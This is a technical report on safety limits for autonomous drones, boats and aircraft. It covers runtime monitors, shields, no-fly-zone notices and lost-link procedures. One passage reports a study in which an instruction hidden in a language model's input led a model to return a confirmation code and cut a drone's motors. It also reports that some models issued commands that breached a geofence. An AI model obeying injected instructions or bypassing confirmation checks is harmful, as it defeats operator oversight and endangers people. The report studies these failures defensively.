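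| No change to the mission | Keep the same parcel and destination | The operator may know why this delivery matters |
| Reversibility | Do not release the parcel or enter a space that the drone cannot leave | The operator can still choose the original route |
| Override | Let the operator stop or change the manoeuvre at any time | The operator may know about traffic that the drone cannot detect |

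Hovering drains the battery, so the list also needs an action for when the charge is low, such as landing at a site the operator chose beforehand, even though a landing is harder to undo than a hover.

Some actions, such as returning to the launch point, should be easier to permit than others, because a needless return usually does less harm than a blocked one. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that checks commands from a language model before passing them to a drone. The server never requires confirmation for an emergency landing or a return to the launch point. If the drone's position data is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone back.

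Designers also have to decide how an override takes effect. On Christensen and colleagues' test boat, the first touch of the joystick adds the operator's command, at half strength, to the automatic one. The boat then phases out the automatic command while the operator's rises to full strength. This smooths the transition, but an operator trying to stop for a swimmer would want the automatic command gone at once.

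### Runtime assurance, step by step

Faulty software can still break written limits. Runtime assurance adds a simple, tested monitor that overrides a complex controller when the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. On the delivery drone, these could be the route-planning software, a routine that brakes to a hover, and a program that compares the drone's motion with the zone boundary.

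It is not enough for the monitor to check that the drone is outside the zone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can't avoid doing so. The vehicle must therefore stay within a smaller "safe set" of positions and speeds from which it can keep obeying the rule indefinitely. For a drone that brakes in a straight line, the edge of that set is:

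highest safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × (distance to boundary − buffer))

Tilted back 30 degrees, the delivery drone slows by about 5.7 m/s every second. To stop outside the 50-metre buffer, it may fly at up to 25 m/s when it is 105 metres from the zone's boundary, but only 15 m/s at 70 metres. If it braked from 25 m/s at 70 metres, it would stop just 15 metres from the boundary.

The monitor can apply this idea to more complicated manoeuvres by repeating four steps many times a second:

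1. Take the route planner's next command and predict the drone's position and speed a moment later.
2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from that point.
3. Check that the simulated drone stays outside the zone throughout and finishes in a state it can maintain, such as a hover. A fixed-wing drone could finish in a safe circle.
4. Pass the command on if the check succeeds. Otherwise, fly the backup.

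Each command that passes the check leaves the drone in a position from which the backup still works, so the drone can use the backup when a later command fails.

This holds only if the prediction is good. Checking simulated positions one second apart would leave gaps of 25 metres, wide enough to miss the corner of a no-fly zone. Longer simulations are also more sensitive to errors in the drone's measured position and speed. Engineers can instead calculate the whole safe set before the flight, which leaves the monitor with little to compute. But they would then have to recalculate the set for each new no-fly zone, whereas a monitor that simulates the backup needs only the new boundary.

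*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of Simplex as constraining the authority of the complex controller, here the route planner. Simplex does not make the planner itself trustworthy. A company can therefore install a new machine-learning planner without verifying the monitor and backup again. It still needs a reasonably good planner, because a drone that the monitor stops every minute will stay out of the zone but deliver very little.

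### Testing the backup with the rest of the vehicle

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex can let the main software do only what the backup is certified to recover from. For example, if the delivery drone's only certified backup were a turn at a 10-degree bank, the monitor would have to intervene 411 metres from a zone instead of 105. For mobile robots, Jäger and colleagues address this limit by certifying several backups and switching between them according to the situation.

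A backup that works in isolation can still fail in the complete vehicle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its planned path near an obstacle. To protect the steering gear, the steering controller limited how quickly it turned the wheels left or right at low speed. In a sharp turn, that limit made the car stray from its path, so the safety system slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection even though both components worked as designed. For the same reason, a drone's braking routine needs testing with its real flight controller and heaviest parcel.

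The monitor may also check too little. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most such systems focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. They do not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to avoid restricted areas later or finish within its remaining budget. A drone could pass every collision check while hovering until it no longer had enough charge to reach a landing site, so its monitor should also check that it can still reach an approved site on its remaining charge.

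Designers must also decide when the backup should hand back control. An "unlatched" monitor returns control to the main software as soon as the vehicle is back in its safe set. With this monitor, if the route planner still had the old route through the no-fly zone, the drone would repeatedly creep forward and brake. A "latched" monitor keeps the backup in control until a stated condition is met. For a drone with an unanswered request, that condition could be the operator's decision.

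Some newer designs avoid abrupt switching altogether. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup, a level 180-degree turn, takes over completely. In September 2024, the system passed all 14 test points on a modified F-16, including some in which the pilot tried to break its limits. The tests covered g-force, altitude and geofences, which are software-defined boundaries that the vehicle must not cross. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands.

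The same approach had previously stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence. The delivery drone flies at 90 km/h, so the test speed was realistic. But 14 successes are too few to show that failures are rare, because a system that failed 19 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 14 independent tests. The F-16 system's model of the aircraft also ignored wind, which affects a small drone more.

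### Shields for route commands

The monitors above deal mainly with motion. A shield can apply similar protection to a sequence of commands such as "fly to waypoint 12" or "stay here". It replaces a command with a safe one only if the original would make a violation unavoidable.

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a shield placed between the route planner and the autopilot of a surveillance drone that flies between 15 waypoints. Under its rules, the drone may fly only between directly connected waypoints. It may enter a restricted operating zone but must leave within two time steps, and it must reach a landing site within ten steps of a low-battery warning.

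In their example, the operator orders the drone to monitor waypoint 12, inside the zone. The planner sends it to waypoint 11 and then to 12, and the shield allows both moves. When the planner tells the drone to stay at 12, the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead, because staying would break the two-step rule. A more cautious design might have kept the drone out of the zone. Because the shield corrects only the last command, the operator sees as much of the location as the rules allow.

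The correction creates another problem, because the planner continues as if the drone were still at waypoint 12. If the operator orders it to waypoint 13, the planner issues a direct move. But the drone is at waypoint 15, which has no direct route to 13, so the shield sends it through waypoint 14. If the operator then orders it back to 12, the shield has to deviate from the planner's route again. One correction can in principle lead to an endless series of further corrections.

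An older type of shield guaranteed that its corrections would end within a fixed number of steps. No such shield exists for this mission, because the operator could always give another order that kept the drone and the planner out of sync. Humphrey and colleagues' "admissible" shield ends the corrections in the fewest possible steps when it can guarantee an end. When it can't, it chooses the correction that could end soonest if later orders help. For instance, when the drone is at 14 but the planner's recorded position is 13, the drone can catch up if the operator orders it to wait at 13. Sending each correction to the planner could prevent much of this confusion, and the operator needs the same information.

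Humphrey and colleagues needed 19 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor to compute a shield for the 15-waypoint map with three rules, including the restricted zone. A shield with only the connected-waypoint and low-battery rules took 690 seconds. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of states needed to describe the rules. A newer computer would be faster, but the delivery drone has only 17.6 seconds before it must turn. This method therefore suits rules that designers know before take-off better than a zone that appears during the flight.

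### Hazards that a map does not show

All these methods need somebody to describe the danger in a form that software can check, such as the coordinates of a no-fly zone. A flag on a buoy may mean that divers are underwater nearby, but a system that only measures distances would treat the buoy as a small obstacle and pass beside it.

Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout to choose a boat's fallback manoeuvre in such cases. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. After an alert, conventional software finds the water in a camera image and marks up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some clearance. The vision-language model then selects one of these numbered paths or the option to hold position. If the model times out or gives an invalid answer, the boat holds position and notifies the operator.

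The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them approved it. The model's choice was the majority result of three attempts.

| Method | Acceptable choice (95% confidence interval) | Among the raters' best choices | Median response time |
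|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout, best overall model | 68% (52–80%) | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% | Almost none |
| Turn to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% | Almost none |

Holding position was unacceptable in more than half of the scenes, so it cannot be assumed safe everywhere. But the model also made an unacceptable choice in 13 of the 40 scenes, even though software had checked every path beforehand. The check kept the boat on the water but could not detect whether a path led towards a diver.

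The model's advantage is also uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap, and Christensen and colleagues selected this model after trying 21 combinations of models and settings on the same scenes, which tends to exaggerate the best performer's advantage. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. One of the faster settings took 6.7 seconds and made an acceptable choice 60 per cent of the time.

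The models were better at describing a danger than at choosing a path away from it. Another language model scored how well they recognised the hazard, explained its implications and suggested a general response, and the best models received 0.87 out of 1. Most of the weakest descriptions involved small or distant cues. About 64 per cent of the answers about diver flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 1.4 per cent of those about fires.

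For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues simulated the boat moving at one knot to see how each choice would change its distance from the fire.

| Method | After 10 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | 0.3 m closer | 1.1 m farther | 3.5 m farther |
| Keep course | 4.0 m closer | 4.3 m closer | 4.3 m closer |
| Turn to starboard | 2.6 m closer | 2.9 m closer | 2.9 m closer |
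| Hold position | No change | No change | No change |

The average gain of 3.5 metres comes largely from one scene, in which the boat moved 19.5 metres farther away. The gain in the other nine scenes averaged about 1.7 metres. All the available paths led forwards from the bow, so the model could not back the boat away from a fire ahead. The figures also leave out the time the model took to answer.

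That time was longer on the water. In five runs with a diver flag, the researchers used a slower setting, chosen for its ability to recognise such flags. They triggered the alert by hand, and the model took roughly 30 seconds to respond. The boat then followed the chosen path until an operator took over and stopped it at the dock. The trial showed that the whole sequence could work on a real boat, but in 30 seconds the delivery drone would travel 750 metres and be well inside the no-fly zone.

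### Keeping the stop beneath the language model

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that safe stopping should not depend on a language model. They had models command drones through their server in 1,037 scored trials, nearly all simulated. Each step typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, with no upper limit on how long it could take. A drone flying at 25 m/s covers about 78 metres in 3.1 seconds, which is more than the delivery drone's whole safety buffer. The server's fixed-rule checks typically added 0.12 milliseconds.

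The models also timed their hovers poorly. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they hovered for between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the target. A model could let time pass only by making another request to the server. Software like this should not time the countdown to the last safe moment.

The server's geofence worked much better. In 110 trials, the researchers told models to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted area. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server rejected it every time. With a similar server that had no geofence, the drone left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials.

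A safeguard that relied on the model's cooperation failed in simulation. When a model issued a dangerous command, such as cutting the drone's motors, the server sent back a warning and a one-time code, and carried out the command only if the model returned the code. The researchers hid an instruction to cut the motors in the model's input. One model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, although the drone was on the ground each time. In a log, a confirmation step like this looks like human approval, but no person has seen the request. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a separate channel that the model can't read or write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built one.

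Their evidence supports fixed checks outside the model more strongly than it supports this particular server. They wrote all the tests themselves, the geofence covered only two dimensions, and the real flights took place at low speed in netted cages. The server also works mostly by rejecting commands and does not fly a recovery manoeuvre. Rejecting new commands would not help the delivery drone, which is already following a route that became unsafe after the operator approved it. The drone needs a monitor that also checks its current route and can start braking.

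The delivery drone could brake to a hover automatically, and a language model could then examine the camera image and choose among checked paths if the operator did not respond. The 16-second delay would matter much less to a hovering drone. This would work less well for a boat beside a fire, because holding position while the model works may be dangerous. The boat would need a simple rule for moving away from heat or smoke, or an answer from the model within a few seconds.

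### When a safety limit is only a cost

Designers can also weaken a limit by letting software weigh it against performance. Suppose a drone scores possible routes, awarding points for speed and deducting 15 for passing too close to another aircraft. It would still choose a close pass that gained 20 points for speed. Raising the penalty to 25 would prevent that choice, but the drone would still choose a close pass that gained 30. With a hard limit, the software would reject any route that passed too close before comparing scores.

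The multi-aircraft simulation in *GURU* illustrates the risk. Its developers trained software to direct teams of aircraft towards an objective against opponents, and counted a simulated world as a success if at least half of the team arrived. Between two stages of training, the success rate rose from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share of worlds with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%.

Fixed rules in the simulation determined which tactics were legal and when the aircraft had to use a fallback. The software that chose the aircraft's short-term movements penalized them for flying too close together but did not forbid it. The developers say this is why collisions could increase as mission performance improved, and they name a hard, independently checked separation limit as the next step. They did not repeat the test with such a limit, so the result does not show how many collisions it would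 prevent or how much it would reduce mission success. The share of aircraft that survived rose slightly, from 0.740 to 0.762, so a designer who looked only at survival and mission success would have missed the increase in collisions.

Hard limits can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbid them to cross a double white line. On a narrow road, a self-driving car behind a badly parked vehicle can't pass without breaking one of these rules. The delivery drone could face a similar conflict if it was hovering at the edge of the no-fly zone and another aircraft approached. The drone's designers have to decide before the flight whether it should enter the zone, descend or stay where it is.

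## When a new no-fly zone appears

A drone's deadlines and safety monitors work only if its software has the no-fly zone's location. When the zone is new, that information has to get from the authority that closed the airspace to the drone while the drone still has room to turn away.

### From the authority to the drone

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues temporary flight restrictions, for example over wildfires, rocket launches and presidential visits. A fire service or police force may request a restriction, but the FAA publishes it. Europe has begun to designate "U-space" airspace, where drones must use digital traffic services. If that airspace is also under air traffic control, controllers can close part of it to drones at short notice to make way for a crewed aircraft.

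Pilots of crewed aircraft learn of most restrictions from NOTAMs, coded text notices that they check before take-off. This doesn't suit a drone that is already flying, so drone traffic services pass restrictions from computer to computer. Under ASTM F3548, a technical standard for these services, the process is roughly as follows:

1. An authorised body enters the restriction as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a boundary, a lower and upper altitude, and a start and end time.
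2. A shared index identifies the companies whose services have asked for updates about that area, and those services receive the details.
3. Each service compares the restriction with its customers' flights and alerts the operators of any that conflict.

European law also requires U-space service providers to keep checking flights they have authorised against new restrictions, and to change or withdraw authorisations if necessary.

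The alert can go to the control station, the drone or both. If it goes only to the control station, the drone cannot calculate when it must turn, and its safety monitor will not stop it at the boundary. The control station should therefore forward the new boundary without waiting for the operator to read the alert.

The authority also has to publish the restriction early enough:

notice needed = delivery delay + response delay + distance to the edge ÷ speed

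A drone flying at 25 m/s needs 200 seconds to leave a zone with a radius of 5 kilometres from its centre. If the alert takes 30 seconds to arrive and the operator takes another 22 to respond, the authority must publish the restriction more than four minutes before it takes effect for the drone to be out in time. A rescue helicopter flying at 60 m/s covers 15 kilometres in that time, so one on its way to a nearby accident may well arrive before the drone has left.

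The system that delivers airspace restrictions can also fail. In January 2023, a fault in the US NOTAM system led the FAA to halt domestic departures for about an hour and a half. A drone's software should likewise treat a feed that has stopped updating as a fault, because an empty list could mean either that there are no restrictions or that none have arrived.

### Checking the source, time and shape

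A digital signature lets the software confirm that a notice came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the official entered the right coordinates or that the notice is current, since somebody could record a genuine notice and resend it a week later. European rules therefore require U-space providers to attach the time of the update to their airspace data, with a version number, a period of validity or both.

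The times in a NOTAM are easy to misread because they are in Coordinated Universal Time, which is two hours behind Copenhagen in summer. Software that mistook a closure from 14:00 to 16:00 for local time would close the zone two hours early and reopen it just as the helicopter arrived. The software also has to compare the closure times with the drone's expected arrival at the zone. A closure that starts in ten minutes need not affect a drone that will have crossed the zone in three, unless something delays it.

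Mistakes about a zone's boundary can be larger than a safety buffer. A radius of three nautical miles is 5.6 kilometres, so software that read the figure as kilometres would put the boundary more than 2.5 kilometres too close to the centre. The summary line of a standard NOTAM rounds the centre of the area to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, which can shift it by about 900 metres north or south. That is more than the delivery drone's distance from the zone, so its software needs the precise boundary from the body of the notice. The software must also distinguish height above the ground from height above sea level. A drone flying 80 metres above a 100-metre hill is 180 metres above sea level, and therefore inside a zone that begins at 150 metres above sea level.

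Once the notice has passed these checks, the software adds a buffer and stores the result as a geofence. Some geofences block the drone, while others only warn the pilot. In January 2025 DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones, replaced the no-fly zones in its US software with warnings that pilots can dismiss. Leaving the decision to the pilot is reasonable when the pilot is flying one drone and looking at the screen, but a warning alone does very little when the operator is busy.

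### Finding a way round

The shortest way round a circular zone is a straight line that just touches the circle, an arc along its edge and another straight line to the destination. Suppose the drone and its destination are on opposite sides of the zone, at distances d and D from the centre, and r is the zone's radius including the buffer. With angles in radians:

detour length = √(d² − r²) + √(D² − r²) + r × (π − arccos(r/d) − arccos(r/D))

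The delivery drone is 600 metres from the edge of the zone. If the zone has a radius of 1 kilometre and the customer lives 4 kilometres beyond its centre, the detour is 6.1 kilometres, compared with 5.6 for the direct route, and adds about 20 seconds. If the radius is 5 kilometres and the customer lives 2 kilometres beyond the far edge, the detour is 17.0 kilometres instead of 12.6 and adds almost three minutes.

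Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, describe a simple rule for search drones. Each drone takes the shortest direct route round no-fly zones such as hospitals and stadiums, and asks a person for help if it can't find a viable path. This is a sensible division of work, but they built the rule only as a mock-up on the operator's screen, so there are no results on how well it would work in flight. The rule also needs a fallback manoeuvre for while the drone waits for help.

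Even a good detour may need clearance from the traffic service, because other operators have planned around the drone's original route. Under the ASTM standard, a drone that leaves its reserved airspace becomes "nonconforming", and an alert goes to the services that manage nearby flights. The alert gives others a chance to keep clear but does not make the detour safe. The drone can avoid this by braking to a hover inside its reserved airspace and then requesting the detour.

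### If the drone is already inside

A geofence that forbids all movement inside a zone will trap any drone that is there when the zone appears, because every command would start in forbidden airspace. The software therefore needs an exit rule that allows moves towards the boundary and rejects moves deeper into the zone. In most cases the drone should start to leave at once and notify the operator on the way.

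A more distant edge is sometimes a better exit than the nearest one. Suppose the drone is 300 metres from the northern edge and 700 metres from the southern one, and the helicopter is approaching from the north. The drone could leave by the northern edge in 12 seconds, but it would be flying towards the helicopter. Leaving by the southern edge takes 28 seconds and is probably safer. The software can make this choice only if the notice includes the helicopter's direction or the drone can detect the helicopter.

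Landing is better if the drone cannot leave the zone in time and there is an approved, empty site below. The drone should keep moving if it is over a crowd, a fire or the helicopter's landing site. Hovering is usually the worst choice, because it keeps the drone in the airspace the authority is trying to clear.

### If the battery won't last

Suppose the drone faces the larger zone with enough charge to fly 20 kilometres, 2 of which it must keep in reserve. It brakes as soon as it receives the notice and hovers while it requests approval. If hovering drains the battery as fast as cruising, every minute of waiting reduces its range by 1.5 kilometres.

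| Option | Distance | Distance plus reserve | Longest wait before this option is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly round the zone to the customer | 17.0 km | 19.0 km | About 40 seconds |
| Return to the launch point | 6 km | 8 km | 8 minutes |
| Land at an approved site nearby | 1.5 km | 3.5 km | 11 minutes |

The drone can therefore hover and ask the operator, but the request should show that the detour will be available for only 40 seconds. If no answer arrives, the drone can keep hovering for several minutes and still get home. It should leave before the eight minutes are up, since a headwind could make the return take longer than planned.

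The return route also needs checking. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang note that when the battery runs low, an autopilot can fly a drone back to its launch point or land it at the nearest predefined pad. If the new zone lies between the drone and its launch point, flying straight back will take the drone through the zone, so landing at the nearest pad outside it is the better default.

Airliners have faced a similar problem. When SpaceX's Starship broke up after launch in January 2025, the FAA kept aircraft out of the area where debris was falling. Several crews holding outside it asked to divert because they were running low on fuel.

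### If the detour meets traffic or another zone

If all five delivery drones take the shortest route round the same zone, their paths converge at its edge. The fleet software can prevent this by giving them different altitudes or sending some round the other side, but it has to plan the detours together. A drone whose detour conflicts with other traffic should hold in its reserved airspace until the traffic service finds a gap.

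Holding position is no longer safe if a crewed aircraft flies towards the drone. Descending is then usually better than entering the zone, because crewed aircraft seldom fly just above the ground. Helicopters do fly that low near their landing sites, so there the drone should move sideways, away from the helicopter's approach.

When there are several zones, the planner has to consider all of them at once, including those not yet in effect. A drone that avoids them one at a time may fly into a pocket between two zones and have too little charge left to get out. If the zones block every route to the customer, the drone should ask the operator for instructions while it still has enough charge to return, and fly home if the operator doesn't answer.

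### If the notice is wrong or forged

An unverified message should be able to make the drone more cautious for a short time, but never to lift a restriction. Obeying a false closure delays the parcel, while obeying a false reopening may put the drone in the helicopter's path. When an unsigned closure arrives, the drone can slow down, hold and ask the operator to confirm it.

The time limit also prevents an attacker from using forged closures to keep a drone hovering until its battery runs low, then collecting the parcel when it lands. Once the limit expires, the drone should return or land at a site that the operator chose before the flight. Whether it could instead continue to the customer depends on the comparison described earlier between the harm of a needless diversion and the harm of an incursion.

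A genuine notice can contain mistakes that checking its signature will not detect. At the latitude of Copenhagen, entering a longitude 0.2 degrees too far west would move the zone by more than 12 kilometres. Software can flag some errors, such as an end time before the start time, or corners listed in an order that makes the boundary cross itself. But it should not discard the notice, because the closure may be real even if the shape is wrong. The drone should hold outside the area while the operator contacts the authority, and treat the closure as real until the authority issues a corrected version. If the drone is already inside the mistaken zone, it should leave as it would leave a correct one.

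### Falling debris and the value of a forecast

The zones discussed so far stay at the location given in the notice. When debris falls from a rocket or satellite, the dangerous airspace moves with it. *GURU* cites a US policy goal of more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, so closures of this kind may become more common.

The *GURU* developers simulated debris from a reentry over Minnesota in January 2026. They used ten scenarios for how the object might have entered and broken up, with 100 fragments and 400 possible descent paths. Dense fragments kept more of their forward motion, while light ones slowed sharply and could drift with the wind. About 2.5 kilometres up at one location, the wind was 6.4 m/s. If it stayed constant all the way down, a light fragment falling from there at 5 m/s would drift about 3.2 kilometres before landing.

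A single outline around all these paths would be a poor guide for aircraft because it leaves out timing. An aircraft and a fragment whose paths cross on the map may pass the same point minutes apart. An aircraft needs to avoid the places where debris will be at its altitude when it arrives, and these may be far from where the debris lands.

The developers then constructed an encounter between falling fragments and an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres. The separation limits were 2 kilometres horizontally and 500 metres vertically, and the simulation checked them once a second. They compared straight flight with two ways of avoiding the debris:

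- **Reactive guidance:** DAIDALUS, NASA software that suggests safe headings from the current positions and velocities of nearby traffic, turned the aircraft. The aircraft still broke the limits at some of the checks.
- **A forecast-based manoeuvre:** A separate planner tested possible turns against the fragments' predicted paths, and DAIDALUS monitored the flight afterwards. This avoided the violations at the sampled times.

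A likely reason for the difference is that DAIDALUS projects traffic forward in a straight line at constant speed, whereas debris slows as it falls into denser air. The protected layer of airspace is 1 kilometre deep. A fragment 3 kilometres above it would enter the layer after 20 seconds and leave after 27 if it kept falling at 150 m/s. If drag cut its average speed to 75 m/s, it would enter after 40 seconds and leave after 53. An aircraft timed to arrive at 45 seconds, when the straight-line projection shows clear air, would meet the fragment.

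The forecast-based planner had information that no real planner would have: the exact state of the aircraft and every fragment, and the fragments' actual future paths. The comparison also covers only one constructed encounter. It shows that a turn based on current motion can fail where a suitable turn exists, but it does not show how often a planner with an uncertain forecast would find that turn.

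Uncertainty would require a choice that the experiment did not include. A planner could accept only a manoeuvre that stays clear of the debris in all ten scenarios, but there may be none. It could instead accept one that works in nine, which looks like a 10 per cent risk. That figure would be right only if the scenarios were equally likely and the tenth was certain to cause a violation. The developers have not calibrated the probabilities.

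The developers also replayed 42 recorded flights against the modelled debris, and 21 of them crossed the hazardous areas. The system accepted eight alternative routes, recorded one "mitigation" and flagged 13 cases for review. These add up to 22, so one flight was presumably counted twice. Nobody flew the alternative routes, and the developers did not check them as a combined plan for several aircraft. In a live event, 13 reviews arriving at once could leave one person with the kind of backlog that Waymo's agents faced in the San Francisco power cut.

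The delivery drone could use the helicopter's flight plan as a forecast. It could choose the side of the zone that the helicopter will not use, and keep a reactive monitor running in case the helicopter changes course.

### What has flown

Airbus is developing the MQ-72C, an uncrewed cargo version of the Lakota military helicopter. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away* that it can navigate around sudden no-fly zones on its own. The helicopter flew five demonstrations for the US Army with a safety pilot who never touched the controls.

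These five flights are a more realistic test than a simulation, but they are too few to show that failures are rare, as are the 14 test points on the modified F-16. The safety pilot's inactivity also doesn't show that the helicopter acted without approval, because a remote operator could have approved a detour from the ground.

Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) reproduces an Airbus release about September flights in Texas, the seventh test event for the version of the helicopter intended for the US Marine Corps. People more than 20 kilometres from the main test team took control of the aircraft, commanded several autonomous behaviours and handed control back. The system now includes a portable tablet for this purpose. The release does not mention no-fly zones or a safety pilot, and it does not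 report failure rates or how long the operators took to assume control, so it cannot confirm how the helicopter handles a sudden closure.

An earlier Lakota test involved a blocked destination, which a detour cannot solve. The test used an H145, the civilian helicopter on which the Lakota is based. According to Shield AI (2026), which supplies autonomy software for the project, the partners' combined systems enabled the helicopter to examine a landing zone, detect obstacles and reroute to another site as needed. A delivery drone whose customer lived inside a new no-fly zone would also need alternative destinations.

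In July 2026, the defence company L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI in which drones rerouted without human input. Some drones detected and analysed electromagnetic threats, such as those from an enemy radar, and shared the data. Shield AI's software, running on an L3Harris Green Wolf, then routed the drones behind them through a safe operating zone. The companies had tested the combined system in simulation in February.

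This resembles the no-fly-zone problem, except that the drones detected the closed area with their own sensors. They had no official notice to authenticate, so a false detection by one drone could have diverted all the drones behind it. L3Harris calls the test successful but does not disclose the number of runs, how often the drones misjudged a threat, how quickly they changed course or how long a human operator would have taken to do the same.

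Airbus divides authority differently in its software for teams of smaller drones, which flew two live missions with a pair of Primoco aircraft at the 2026 Berlin air show. The software can replan a mission while it is under way, but Airbus says the operator must give final authorisation for all critical decisions. The company does not specify whether a detour round newly closed airspace would count as critical.

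## When communications are lost

An operator who is slow to approve a detour may still answer before the drone has to turn, but if the radio link fails, neither an approval nor a veto can reach the drone. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the drone should do, and that decision has to be programmed into its software.

This lost-link logic usually follows five steps:

1. Notice that messages have stopped arriving.
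2. Wait briefly on the approved route in case the link comes back.
3. Hold position by hovering or circling.
4. Try to reconnect, for example by switching networks or climbing above an obstruction.
5. If that fails, return to the launch point, land nearby or continue to the destination.

Under a US military procedure published by the digital-rights group EFF, a Shadow drone that has had no link for 15 seconds flies to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and circles there. If the link is still down an hour later, the drone stops its engine and comes down by parachute.

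### Noticing that the link has failed

A drone and its control station typically exchange short "heartbeat" messages, often about once a second. One missing message is weak evidence that the link has failed. If interference destroyed one message in 20 at random, three in a row would go missing about once every two hours, and five in a row less than once in 900 hours. In practice, messages often go missing in bursts, for instance when a building blocks the signal, so the system cannot tell a brief fade from a broken antenna just by counting missed messages.

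A link can also fail while some data still gets through. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024) counts a link as interrupted if it is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or too unreliable. It treats the interruption as a lost link only when it lasts longer than a set "decision time". In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare the process to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, when scraps of speech still get through for a while but too few for a conversation.

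If the software declares the link lost only after 10 seconds without a message, a link that delivers one message every nine seconds will never count as lost, even though the operator can't control the drone. The software should instead check what share of recent messages arrived and how late they were.

The uplink, which carries commands to the drone, and the downlink, which carries its position, status and pictures back, can fail separately. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) counts the failure of either as a lost link. A drone can detect a failed uplink because the control station's heartbeat messages stop arriving. It can't detect a failed downlink that way, so the station's messages need to confirm what the station last received from the drone.

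### How long to wait

A short timer makes the drone abandon deliveries because of brief fades, while a long one lets it fly a long way without supervision. Suppose brief outages last 4 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The share that outlasts a timer of t seconds is:

share of outages that trigger the timer = e^(−t ÷ 4)

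Some outages are permanent. If one outage in 100 is permanent and the rest are brief fades, the chance that a link is gone for good rises with every second of silence:

chance of permanent failure = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−t ÷ 4))

| Timer | Brief outages that trigger it | Distance flown at 25 m/s | Chance that the failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% | 125 m | 3% |
| 10 s | 8% | 250 m | 11% |
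| 15 s | 2.4% | 375 m | 30% |
| 20 s | 0.7% | 500 m | 60% |
| 30 s | 0.06% | 750 m | 95% |

In a fleet with 100 brief outages a day, a 10-second timer would trigger about eight times a day and a 30-second timer about once every 18 days. But with the no-fly zone 600 metres ahead, a 30-second wait would take the delivery drone 150 metres past the boundary, so the drone still has to act by the last safe moment, even if the timer has not run out.

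Using one timer for every action is a poor design because some actions disrupt a delivery much more than others. A few seconds of needless hovering barely delay a parcel, whereas a needless return cancels the delivery. The drone could slow down after three seconds without contact, hover after ten and start for home after two minutes. Even if 8 per cent of brief outages last long enough for the drone to stop, almost all of those deliveries would then resume.

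Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, and in controlled airspace, circling may cause more trouble than carrying on. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which proposed a decision time of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. At 90 m/s, an aircraft flies almost 22 kilometres in 240 seconds. A decision time of 240 seconds is acceptable on a long, straight route that controllers already know about, but would be far too long for a delivery drone among buildings.

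### Trying to reconnect

A second network helps only if the same fault doesn't disable both. Two radios that use the same mast, for instance, fail together when it loses power. A drone behind a building may be able to restore the link by climbing, or another drone could relay its messages.

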